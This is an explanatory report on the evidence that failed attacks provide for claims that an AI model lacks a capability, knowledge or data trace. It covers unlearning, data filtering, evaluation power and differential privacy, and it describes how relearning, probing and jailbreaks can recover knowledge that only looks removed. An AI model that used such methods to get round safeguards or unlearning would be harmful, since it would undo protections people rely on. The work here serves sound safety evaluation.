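# What a failed attack can and cannot show about a capability being absent from an AI model

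## Why the failure of an attack has two explanations

An absence claim is a statement that an AI model lacks something, such as a capability, a body of knowledge or any trace of particular training data. A trace is any effect of the data on the model that would let someone tell that the developer used it. Developers make absence claims when they answer requests to delete personal data, try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, or decide whether a model is safe to release. They usually support these claims with failed attacks. An attack is any attempt to bring out the capability, knowledge or trace, whether by prompting the model, training it further or analysing its outputs statistically. The attacker is often the developer's own evaluator.

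Suppose an evaluator tests an attack on 200 models, knowing that half of them retain a trace of some deleted dataset. The attack flags 9 of the 100 models with the trace and 5 of the 100 without it. The evaluator then runs the attack on a new model, and the attack does not flag it. This result is almost no evidence that the trace is absent, because the attack failed to flag 91 of the models with the trace and 95 of those without it. Someone who had given even odds that the new model retained the trace should now put the chance at 91 in 186, or 49 percent.

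A second attack, aimed at a stronger trace, flags 91 of the 100 models that retain it and 5 of the 100 that do not. At that rate of false alarms, roughly the most any attack could flag is 9 of 100 models with the faint trace and 91 of 100 with the strong one. If the second attack does not flag a new model, the chance that the trace is there falls from one half to 9 in 104, about 9 percent. The two results look the same on paper because in both cases the evaluator attacked the model and found nothing.

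An attack can fail because there was nothing to find or because the attack was too weak to find what was there. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* for tests of whether anyone could identify individuals from a released dataset or model. They add that a test can also miss leakage because it covers too few records or reports an average that hides the few people most exposed.

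*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an older cybersecurity case that shows how large the gap between a weak attack and a strong one can be. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Because the model had not changed, the low score reflected how it was first tested, not a lack of capability.

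Psychologists who study children know that a child may fail a task because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember, and still have the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same pattern in language models. In one comparison, they asked a model in words which word was most likely to come next in a text, and separately measured the probability it assigned to the right word. Across their tasks, models scored lower in the more demanding format, which in this comparison was the question in words, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. An attack that works well on a large model may therefore be a poor one for a small model.

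### Where developers claim absence

The oldest setting is the deletion request. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that the legal question is still open. Deleting a model because one person among thousands asks would be extreme, and training a new one without that person's data is expensive. These drawbacks led to interest in unlearning, a cheaper approach that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the data. A developer who uses unlearning must then show that no trace of the data remains.

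*Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, describes how researchers usually check that data has been deleted from a model. They run an attack that tries to recover the data, and count the deletion as a success if the attack does about as well as a coin toss. Shrishak objects that a well-built model resists such attacks anyway. If the attack would have failed before the deletion too, its failure afterwards is no evidence that anything was deleted.

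A second legal setting is the claim that a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) said that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it by reasonable means is insignificant for every person whose data went into it.

In safety work, the thing absent from a model is more often knowledge than data. Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge after training, while others filter the training data so that the model never meets it. In 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said one reason to filter is that methods that remove knowledge after training can struggle to do so fully without damaging other abilities. Its researchers used a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful material, such as information on chemical and biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also filtered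 out biology-related content, and the University of Oxford (2025) described the aim as "to deny the model this knowledge entirely". The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data.

Filtering a model's training data does not establish that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download, apparently had capability in biology even though OpenAI had cut back its biology-related training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that its biology results were on trend. One would expect gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut back in this way.

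In evaluations before release, the developer claims that the model never acquired a dangerous capability, or not enough of it to matter, rather than that the capability was deleted. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, often rest on the premise that a model which shows no such capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. The reliability of that premise depends on how good the evaluations are.

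### Hiding and removing

A developer can stop a model from showing a capability without removing it. Many people call both "unlearning", but Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of its outputs.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a clear example of a model with a hidden capability. When a user asks about certain sensitive topics, including some in cybersecurity, a safeguard sends the question to a less capable model. A small group of cyberdefenders can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. If an outsider's prompts fail to draw the capability out of Fable 5, that is evidence that the safeguards work, not that the capability is absent, since Anthropic has described it as present. A good safeguard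 may be enough for a model that people can reach only through the company's service. Hiding a capability gives much less protection when anyone can download the model's parameters, because users can then change the model.

A developer who tries to remove knowledge from a model may only hide it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports models that pass the standard checks. They score badly on the material they should have forgotten, attacks on their outputs find little, and they still do well on everything else. Yet substantial information about the forgotten material can be recovered from their internal representations, the numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), makes a broader claim about methods that adjust a model's parameters step by step to change its outputs. It says that all such methods leave intact the internal pathways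 through which an attacker can get the knowledge back. That is a broad conclusion about a field that is still changing, but it is consistent with the first paper's result.

Removing data does not guarantee outputs free of the unwanted content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman but might still draw something very like him, because generative models combine what they have learned. A model can therefore contain no trace of certain data and still have the capability that removing the data was meant to eliminate.

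Attacks differ in how deep they go:

- **Prompting.** The evaluator asks for the knowledge or sets the task, then tries again with other wordings, other formats or better tools. This reaches only what the model can be brought to output.
- **Membership inference.** The attacker shows the model a record and guesses, from how the model responds, whether that record was in the training data. A correct guess can itself be revealing. If the data came from a rowing club, for instance, it tells the attacker that someone is a member.
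- **Relearning.** The attacker trains the model a little further, often on a few samples of the forgotten material, and sees whether the rest comes back. *PrivUn* (2026) notes that placing samples in the prompt can sometimes do the same without any training.
- **Probing.** The evaluator trains a small classifier on the model's internal representations to see whether the information is still there, even if the model never outputs it.

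The kind of absence that a failed attack can be evidence for depends on the attack. According to *PrivUn*, three common unlearning benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP) test only against attackers who observe the model's outputs, so a model could pass all three with the knowledge hidden rather than removed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses deeper attacks on Evo 2, combining further training on the kind of viral sequences that the model's developers left out of its training data with probes of its hidden layers before and after that training.

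### False alarms, misses and power

Statistics has standard terms for the two ways an attack can go wrong. A test starts from a null hypothesis, which stands until the data count strongly enough against it. The alternative hypothesis is its opposite. From here on, the null hypothesis is that the capability is absent, the alternative is that it is present, and an alarm is a result indicating that it is present.

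| | Trace absent (null hypothesis true) | Trace present (alternative true) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | False alarm, or type I error: 5 in 100 for both attacks | Detection: 9 in 100 for the first attack, 91 in 100 for the second |
| **No alarm** | Correct silence: 95 in 100 for both attacks | Miss, or type II error: 91 in 100 for the first attack, 9 in 100 for the second |

The power of an attack is how often it raises the alarm when the trace or capability is present, which is one minus its miss rate. The first attack has a power of 9 percent and the second 91 percent, even though both have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Power therefore can't be inferred from the false-alarm rate. An attack that never raised the alarm would have a rate of zero for both.

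Some papers use the reverse convention and take presence as the null hypothesis. A type I error then means declaring a model clean when the trace is still there, which this report calls a miss. Equivalence trials in medicine are similar, in that researchers assume two treatments differ until the data show otherwise. A reader who sees "type I error of 5 percent" therefore needs to know which mistake is meant. When absence is the null hypothesis, the developer gets the benefit of the doubt, and a weak attack will nearly always leave that hypothesis standing. This is why a report of a failed attack should also state the attack's power.

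### Why presence is easier to show

One successful attack can be enough to show that a model has a capability. Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluations as giving a lower bound on what a model can do. A claim that the capability is absent covers every attack someone might reasonably try, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The EDPB accordingly told regulators that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly says that unlearning benchmarks can confirm that unlearning failed but cannot certify that it succeeded.

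Successful attacks need checking too, because some are false alarms. Brännvall and colleagues imagine a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Even if the model leaks nothing, running this test on a thousand training records should produce about one flag by chance, and a few more would not stand out. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that an attack can also put the information into the model, through further training or a long prompt, so that the evaluator blames the unlearning for something the attack did. *Deep Ignorance* reports a related result, that filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when it was provided in the prompt.

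In privacy cases, an attacker may also guess correctly from general knowledge. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, give the example of someone who learns that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. That inference does not come from Connor's data. When nobody can trace how an inference arises, the guidelines suggest comparing two versions of the model or dataset, one produced with the person's records and one without. An inference counts against the claim of anonymity only if it requires the version produced with those records.

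### When absence of evidence is evidence

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the best-known warning against treating a failure to find something as proof that it isn't there. It discusses clinical trials that find no significant difference between two treatments, which doctors then call "negative". One such trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, and at the usual threshold it had the same chance if the treatments were equally good. Its failure to find a difference was therefore no evidence that the treatments were equal, which makes it even less informative than the failure of the first attack above. The investigators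 still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their own margin of error allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Altman and Bland give other examples of this lapse. They cite a survey of 71 trials without a significant result, of which only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference between treatments. They also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent.

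These cases all have low power, and the slogan holds only for such cases. If an attack's power exceeds its false alarm rate, its failure is always some evidence that the capability is absent. A failed attack with 9 percent power lowers the probability that the capability is present from 50 percent to 49 percent, while one with 91 percent power lowers it from 50 percent to 9 percent.

Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They argue that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluator has drawn out all of its ability. In their view, a failure is not strong evidence of absence "on its own". They are right about attacks of unknown power, and the jump from 5 to 71 percent on the same model supports them. But the evaluator in the opening case also had 100 models known to retain the trace, and the second attack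 had detected it in 91 of them. That record makes the attack's failure informative about traces at least as strong as those in the 100 models, though it could still miss a fainter one.

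## Stating the absence claim so that it can be tested

A developer who says that a model lacks something may mean one of three things. A no-trace claim is that nobody can distinguish the treated model, which the developer has tried to clean, from a reference model that was never trained on the data to be removed. A no-information claim is that nobody can recover the answer to a particular question from the model's weights. A low-rate claim is that an attacker with stated access and a stated budget succeeds less often than some threshold. A failed attack can support one of these claims and have no bearing on the others, so an evaluator needs to know which claim is at issue before choosing an attack.

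### No trace

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that only the no-trace claim should be called "machine unlearning". Its definition starts from a training set and a forget set, the exact part of the training set whose influence the developer must remove. Because training starts from random parameters, retraining without the forget set can give a different model each time, so it produces a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the treated models follow that same distribution. Large models rarely meet this standard, so most researchers require only that the distance between the two distributions, on a measure they choose, stay below a tolerance.

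*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) states the claim as a game. An adversary chooses the training data, receives the trained model and picks the examples to forget. A challenger then makes two models, one by unlearning those examples and one by retraining without them, and the adversary has to tell which is which. In the white-box version the adversary sees the parameters, and in the black-box version it can only send inputs and read outputs. The unlearning method passes if no adversary with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance.

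None of the four unlearning methods tested on a small image classifier passed. The adversary won more than 60 percent of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of images. It could often identify the treated model by its membership inference scores, because unlearning had pushed them below those of a reference model that had never seen the images. An evaluator who treats the lowest score as the best would have ranked such a treated model above the reference model.

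An unlearning method can also lose this game for reasons unrelated to leftover data. If the method is deterministic, the adversary, who has the original model and knows the method, can run it and see which of the two models matches the result. Brimhall and colleagues prove that if the original training was random, no deterministic method can pass unless it reproduces the retrained model exactly.

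*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a similar problem with the reference model. The experiment removed ten random images from an image classifier's training data and compared several treated models with a reference model retrained without them. It also included models retrained from scratch without the ten images, but with a different batch size or half as many training steps. With zero tolerance, three of the four statistical tests distinguished even these models from the reference every time, because the tests detected the difference in training settings.

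The paper's remedy is to test whether the treated models are closer to the retrained models than to the original ones. All the retrained models passed this test, and three of the four unlearning methods failed. Passing supports a much weaker claim, since a treated model just over halfway from the original to the retrained models would pass while still carrying some influence of the data. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) changes the reference instead. It compares the treated model with one trained without the data and then put through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to remove, so that both models include any random noise the procedure adds.

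### Weights that could have come from other data

These definitions all concern a procedure and the range of models it can produce. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives a further reason not to define unlearning by a single set of weights: the same weights could have come from different data.

Their argument, known as forgeability, relies on the fact that each training step averages the adjustments calculated from a small batch of examples, and a different batch can give almost the same average. Suppose a company has logged every step and is asked to delete someone's record. It can replace each batch that contained the record with a batch that doesn't but produces nearly the same step. The edited log then shows a way to reach the existing weights without the record, although the company has not changed the model.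 If "unlearned" means "has weights that training without the record could produce", the model already meets that definition. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only the process by which a company unlearns. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers the same substitution as a defence for a company accused of having trained on someone's record.

Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to catch than this implies. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the result of a training step varies when someone honestly repeats it on different computers, which round numbers differently. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, for several classes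 of model, the data points that can stand in for a given one occupy a tiny part of the space of possible data. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which a statistical check might flag.

These replies make a false log harder to pass off, but they don't refute the conceptual point that the weights alone do not show where they came from, because in both cases the auditor catches the forger by examining the training record. An attack on one treated model can still find a trace, but to support a claim that a procedure leaves no trace, an evaluator has to run the procedure many times with fresh randomness and attack the resulting models.

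### No information

A hazardous fact may appear in thousands of documents, and someone worried about it cares little which of them the model saw. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the fact itself. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct year is 1948. If it had been 1949, and the training data had given that date, the weights after successful unlearning should look the same, apart from the randomness of training.

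In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The claim is then

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that the treated weights reveal about the answer. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, it ranges from zero, when the weights are no help, to one bit, when they settle the question. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer by guesswork. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago.

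A successful attack sets a minimum on this mutual information. If an attacker with the weights names the right year with probability p, the minimum is 1 − H(p) bits by a standard result in information theory, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 90 percent accuracy, the weights must reveal at least 0.53 bits. At 50 percent the minimum is zero, which puts no limit on what a better attacker could find, so Deeb and Roger say only that accuracy near chance means the information is "probably low".

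*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the idea to a model's internal representations. It separates the information that only the original model holds from the residual knowledge it shares with the unlearned model, and treats a low residual as the better assurance. However, information that is absent from the representations may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that probes had little success on models treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method, even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) could still extract the knowledge.

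### How the three claims come apart

In the table, the fact to be forgotten is the year the WHO was founded. The low-rate claim here is that an attacker who asks for the year rarely gets it.

| Case | No trace | No information | Low rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains without one web page that gives the year, but other pages repeat it | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The developer overwrites every parameter with a random number | Fails | Holds | Holds |
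| The developer leaves the model alone and adds a filter that blocks questions about the WHO, and the attacker can only send prompts | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The developer retrains without any text that reveals the year, but the attacker can connect the model to a search engine | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The web-page case is ordinary. Yoon and colleagues note that if the same information appears elsewhere in the training data, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that even a unique item can reappear. A model retrained without a particular phone number might still generate it because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. *CAFÉ* (2025) makes a related point about deleting a whole column of a dataset. If a bank retrains a lending model without applicants' incomes, for example, income can still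 affect the predictions through something it influences, such as where people live.

Like a filter, changes inside the model can block a capability without removing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most left the information they were meant to remove in the middle layers, where adjusting the internal signals could restore it. In Deeb and Roger's experiments on language models, further training on some of the facts the models had been trained to forget brought back most of the accuracy on others.

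Yoon and colleagues add a case in which the trace is a skill. A developer trains a model on worked maths solutions from another company's model, without permission, and later has to remove their influence. If the treated model refuses to answer those problems, a low-rate claim about them holds. But the solutions still influence the model if it is better at maths than a reference model that was never trained on them.

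A benchmark result can therefore support a narrower claim than the word "unlearning" suggests. TOFU's original design compares the treated model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues found that some later papers drop the comparison and only count failures to reproduce the answer. WMDP measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and has no defined forget set, so a low score can support only a low-rate claim. A lower score is not always better, because a retrained model may give partly correct answers where a model that refuses everything scores zero.

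Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping information out of the outputs is often enough. In those cases the developer may need only a low-rate claim about prompting, but for an open-weight model the claim has to cover attackers who retrain it. If a law requires removing a person's data from the model itself, the developer needs something close to a no-trace claim.

### What it means for a model to lack a capability

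A dangerous capability often has no forget set and no single answer that would reveal it, so evaluators need an account of what it means for a model to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They mean that there is some set of background conditions, such as a way of prompting the model or sampling its answers, under which the model reliably succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand and do not assume that models have intentions.

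They suggest a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct. But the model will still output 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it was not adding.

On this account, a model lacks a capability only if no suitable set of conditions would let it succeed. A failed attack rules out only the conditions it used, just as misjudging a vase in a badly lit room does not show that someone cannot tell a Ming vase from a forgery.

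Refusals need separate treatment, because counting them as failures measures the safeguard and the capability together. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. For a low-rate claim about ordinary users, all 100 questions count, so the success rate is 8 percent. Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals, because the model was not trying to do the task, which leaves 8 successes in 10 attempts. They would also want more than ten attempts before drawing a conclusion.

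Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so on their account training it further produces a different model. A successful relearning attack then shows what someone can make from the released weights, and whether the original model "had" the capability is partly a matter of definition. The risk from an open-weight model is the same however that question is settled, so anyone claiming absence should state whether the claim covers modified versions.

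Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that it is hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. Absence claims face a larger difficulty, because nobody can try every set of conditions. Under their protocol, an evaluator tries several. They also allow for narrower claims about a particular deployment, in which the evaluator states what can vary. For example, a chatbot's customers may be able to change only their prompts. A claim restricted in this way is a low-rate claim, which an evaluator can test.

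### Who has to prove what

Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts to extract a capability and all of them fail. These failures would not overturn a starting presumption that the capability is absent. They also would not overturn a presumption that the attack works at least one time in 100, because an attack with exactly that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 90 percent of the time. Ten failures are therefore enough for the developer if the evaluator starts by presuming absence, but far too few if the evaluator starts from the second presumption.

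Medicine uses the second approach when the aim is to show that treatments are similar. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers presume that a new treatment is worse than the old one by at least some margin, and the data have to rule that out. An equivalence trial must rule out a difference of that size in either direction, usually with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The trial of treatments for bleeding that Altman and Bland criticised would have failed with a margin of 10 percentage points, since its results allowed for a difference of 20.

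*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) applies this method to unlearning, where, according to the paper, researchers typically judge similarity by inspection. It compares how much forgotten information an attack recovers under different conditions, using a margin of 5 percentage points set in advance. The margin reflects what the experiment can resolve, since results on one dataset varied by 3 to 4 points between random starts. The paper also asserts that a difference within this margin is too small to matter to an attacker, which is a separate judgement.

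An absence claim usually calls for the one-sided version of the test, because an attack success rate below the threshold is not a concern. The null hypothesis is then that the capability is present at or above the threshold, and the usual 5 percent limit applies to the chance of wrongly concluding that it is absent. No finite test can establish that a rate or mutual information is exactly zero, so a developer who wants to prove absence has to state what level would be negligible.

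Reversing the null hypothesis stops a developer from benefiting from a small number of trials, but it does not correct for a weak attack. A thousand failures of a weak prompt can show that this prompt rarely works, but they are little evidence of what a skilled attacker with the same access could do.

Some proposed tests still leave the burden of proof with the evaluator. The three-way comparison in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* takes effective unlearning as its null hypothesis. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model an auditor who runs several tests and declares a company non-compliant if it fails any of them. The company decides how thoroughly to unlearn by weighing the model's performance against the risk of a fine, so it gains when the auditor's tests are weak. There is a case for this arrangement when the result is a penalty, since a regulator should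 first have evidence of wrongdoing. The case is much weaker when a developer relies on absence to release a model or treat it as anonymous, because the developer is then asking others to accept a risk and should have to show that the risk is below the threshold.

### What to fix in advance

An evaluator who chooses the terms of the test after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. Five things need to be settled beforehand, and they belong in the claim itself:

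- **Access.** The claim should say whether the attacker can only send prompts or also has the weights, the original model or the training data. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, separate an outsider, who sees only the treated model and asks whether a record was ever in its training data, from an evaluator, who asks whether the model treats that record as a retrained one would. A model can do well against the outsider and still differ from retraining.
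- **Budget.** This covers the number of attempts, the computing power, any further training and the tools around the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, marks a paper down if it tests a model that can reason at length or use tools without reporting whether those features were on.
- **Data.** The evaluator has to name the records or questions to test, and anything the attacker already knows. Deeb and Roger give their attacker some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that cannot be inferred from them, so that the attack does not teach the model the answers. Naderloui and colleagues warn that testing randomly chosen records understates the risk to the most exposed ones.
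- **Scoring rule.** The rule defines a success and says how to count refusals and partly correct answers. For a no-trace claim the best score is the one closest to the reference model's, which may not be the lowest.
- **Threshold.** It has to be above the rate that guessing would achieve and low enough for the harm in question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds that existing sets of test prompts are adequate for detecting a harm rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000, so "the model passed" means little without the number.

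With these settled, "the model has forgotten the material" might become "an attacker who has the weights, 600 of the deleted facts to train on and one day on a single graphics processor will correctly answer fewer than 30 percent of four-option questions about the other deleted facts." Guessing would give 25 percent.

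## What the best possible attack could detect

For a given claim and level of attacker access, there is a limit to how well any attack can perform. Training is random, so a model with a trace and a model without it sometimes look the same, and no attack can then tell them apart. Someone who knows how often each kind of evidence appears in the two cases can use statistics to calculate the limit and find the attack that reaches it.

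### The likelihood ratio

Suppose an attack scores each model on how strongly it seems to retain some deleted data. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of models that get each score.

| Score | Trace absent | Trace present | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Low | 19 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Middle | 60 | 35 | 0.58 |
| High | 16 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Very high | 4 | 20 | 5 |

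The likelihood ratio is how often a score occurs when the trace is present, divided by how often it occurs when the trace is absent. In this example, very low scores point to the trace because unlearning can overshoot, as it did for Brimhall and colleagues.

An evaluator who can accept false alarms on 5 percent of clean models should flag every model with a very low or very high score. This gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 percent and detects 40 percent of the models with the trace. An evaluator who regards only high scores as suspicious would flag every model with a very high score and one in sixteen of those with a high score. The false-alarm rate is again 5 percent, but this rule detects only about 21 percent of the models with the trace.

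Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the most powerful one raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio is above some cutoff. This result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, generalises the first evaluator's choice. If some results fall exactly at the cutoff, the test flags a random share of them to use up the permitted false alarms.

To prove this, let p be the probability of a result when the trace is absent, q its probability when the trace is present, and h the cutoff. The sum of q − hp over the results a test flags equals the test's power minus h times its false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio test flags every result for which q − hp is positive and none for which it is negative, so no other test can have a higher sum. Another test with the same false-alarm rate therefore cannot have more power.

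The lemma compares two fully specified cases, but a claim that some trace remains usually covers traces of many strengths, and the best test for a strong trace may not be the best for a faint one. Also, nobody knows the figures in the two middle columns for a large model, so an evaluator has to estimate them, for instance by training shadow models (extra models built with and without the data) and comparing their outputs.

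### The trade-off curve

Repeating the calculation at every false-alarm rate gives the trade-off curve. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines this curve as the lowest miss rate any test can reach at each false-alarm rate. The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate and the vertical axis shows the miss rate. In the example, the curve starts at a miss rate of 100 percent with no false alarms. It falls to 80 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, to 60 percent at 5 percent and to 45 percent at 24 percent. Its steepness at each point is the likelihood ratio of the results the test is just starting to flag, so it drops steeply at first and then levels off.

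The straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right represents random guessing. Someone who ignores the model and reports a trace at random 5 percent of the time will miss 95 percent of the traces. The closer the curve is to this line, the less any attack can detect. If the curve stays close to the two axes, the best attack is nearly always right.

A real attack with a particular cutoff is a single point on this graph, and it can only be on or above the curve. The evaluator who flagged only high scores is at 5 percent false alarms and 79 percent misses, well above the curve's 60 percent misses at the same false alarm rate.

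This holds for every kind of attack, including ones nobody has invented. Anyone attacking a model's weights processes them in some way, whether by prompting the model, training it further or feeding its internal representations to a probe, and then turns the result into a yes or no. The whole procedure is itself a test on the weights, so it can't beat the best such test. The general result is called the data-processing inequality in information theory. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves it for private data releases, and Dong and colleagues state it for trade-off curves, which processing can raise but never lower.

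An attacker may use outside knowledge, such as a textbook to train the model on. This does not lower the curve as long as the textbook would be the same whether or not the model had the trace. Evidence that depends on the trace, such as the training log, can lower it. Each kind of access therefore has its own curve, and the curve for someone who has the weights is never above the curve for someone who can only send prompts.

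The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse. If one body of evidence has a curve on or below another's at every false-alarm rate, some randomised procedure can turn the first into evidence statistically identical to the second. The curves therefore capture everything about the two bodies of evidence that matters for telling the cases apart.

### A strong trace and a blunt attack

When scores follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the trade-off curve has a simple formula. The best score that anyone could compute from a model is scaled so that its average is 0 when the trace is absent and μ when it is present, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The number μ is the separation between the two cases.

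For a score of x, the likelihood ratio is e^(μx − μ²/2). This rises with x, so the best test simply raises the alarm when the score passes some cutoff t. Let Φ(z) be the normal distribution function, the probability that a Gaussian variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − μ). Writing α for the false-alarm rate and eliminating t gives the curve:

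miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the cutoff t is 1.645 and the power is Φ(μ − 1.645).

| Separation | Highest power at 5% false alarms | Highest power at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 26% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% |
| 4 | 99% | 82% |

Dong and colleagues consider a separation of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 hardly private at all, because at 3 an attacker can get both error rates down to 7 percent.

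If an evaluator attacks a model with a separation of 3 badly, the evaluator's score is the best score plus random noise with a standard deviation of just under 10. The two averages are still 3 apart, but the scores are ten times as spread out, so the separation falls to 0.3. Although the model is the same, the power falls from 91 to 9 percent.

In the opening example of the 200 models, one attack had 9 percent power because the trace was faint. Here the trace is strong but the attack is weak, and an evaluator who saw only the alarms could not tell the two situations apart. A power of 9 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent gives one point on the graph, and the model's own curve must pass through or below that point. The curves for separations of 0.3, 3 and 30 all do, so results from a weak attack set a minimum on what the best attack could detect but no maximum.

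### What epsilon and delta limit

Setting a maximum on what any attack could detect requires a proof about the procedure that produced the model. Differential privacy, which applies to procedures that use randomness, is the standard way to provide such a proof for training data. For example, a hospital that publishes its patients' average cholesterol level can add enough random noise to mask any one patient's contribution. A developer can similarly add noise during training to mask the contribution of any one training example.

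The definition has two parameters, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Let S be the set of outputs for which an attack reports that the record is present, and suppose that only D contains the record. The left side is then the attack's power, and the probability on the right is its false-alarm rate. Wasserman and Zhou (2008) show in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* that when delta is zero, the power of any test is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, power is therefore at most 5.5 percent when epsilon is 0.1, 14 percent when it is 1, and 37 percent when it is 2.

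When epsilon is 3, the same formula gives 100 percent, which is no limit. But the definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, and this adds a second constraint. Kairouz and colleagues prove that a procedure satisfies the definition exactly when every test obeys both of these:

false-alarm rate + e^ε × miss rate ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε × false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − δ

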